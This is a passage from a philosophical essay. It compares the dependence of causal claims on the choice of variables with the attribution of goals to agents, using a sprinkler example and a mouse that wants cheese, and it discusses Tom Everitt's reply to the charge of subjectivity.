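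### The comparison with causation

Causal claims also depend on a choice of variables, but few people conclude that causes are up to the observer. Tom Everitt has made this point in online discussions of his work, arguing that choosing variables means specifying how to measure and set each quantity. Once that is clear, an experiment's results will have the same probabilities whoever runs it. If a person and a sensor detect a purple cube in different ways, they are using different variables rather than disagreeing about the same one. Everitt adds that people have the same problem when they use words to refer to things, so it is no worse for causal models than for ordinary language.

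This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dependence on variables is enough to make goals subjective. It covers relativity of description and relativity of evidence, but whether it covers relativity of fact depends on which claim about goals is being made. Suppose a sprinkler makes the soil moist, and the moist soil makes the grass greener. In a model with only the sprinkler and the grass, the sprinkler is a direct cause of the greener grass. If someone adds soil moisture to the model, the sprinkler is still a cause, but an indirect one. It is therefore a direct cause only relative to the smaller set of variables.

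Claims about goals divide in the same way. "The mouse adapts to where the cheese is" is like "the sprinkler affects the grass", and it stays true when someone adds hunger to the model. "The mouse wants cheese for its own sake" is more like "the sprinkler affects the grass directly", and for a hungry mouse it is true only in the model without hunger.

Attributing goals to an agent also requires an assumption about what makes an agent rational, which identifying causes does not. Two people who use the same variables and know the result of every possible experiment on them will agree about which variables affect which. But they could still disagree about whether the mouse loves or hates cheese if they make different assumptions about rationality.

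In another respect, whether an agent wants something "for its own sake" may depend less on the choice of variables than whether one thing causes another "directly". There may always be another step between a cause and its effect, in which case no cause is direct in a detailed enough model. But a mouse's chain of reasons can end. Suppose an experimenter cut off everything that relieving hunger leads to, and the mouse still worked to relieve its hunger. Adding variables further down the chain could not then show that the mouse wanted relief only as a means to something else.
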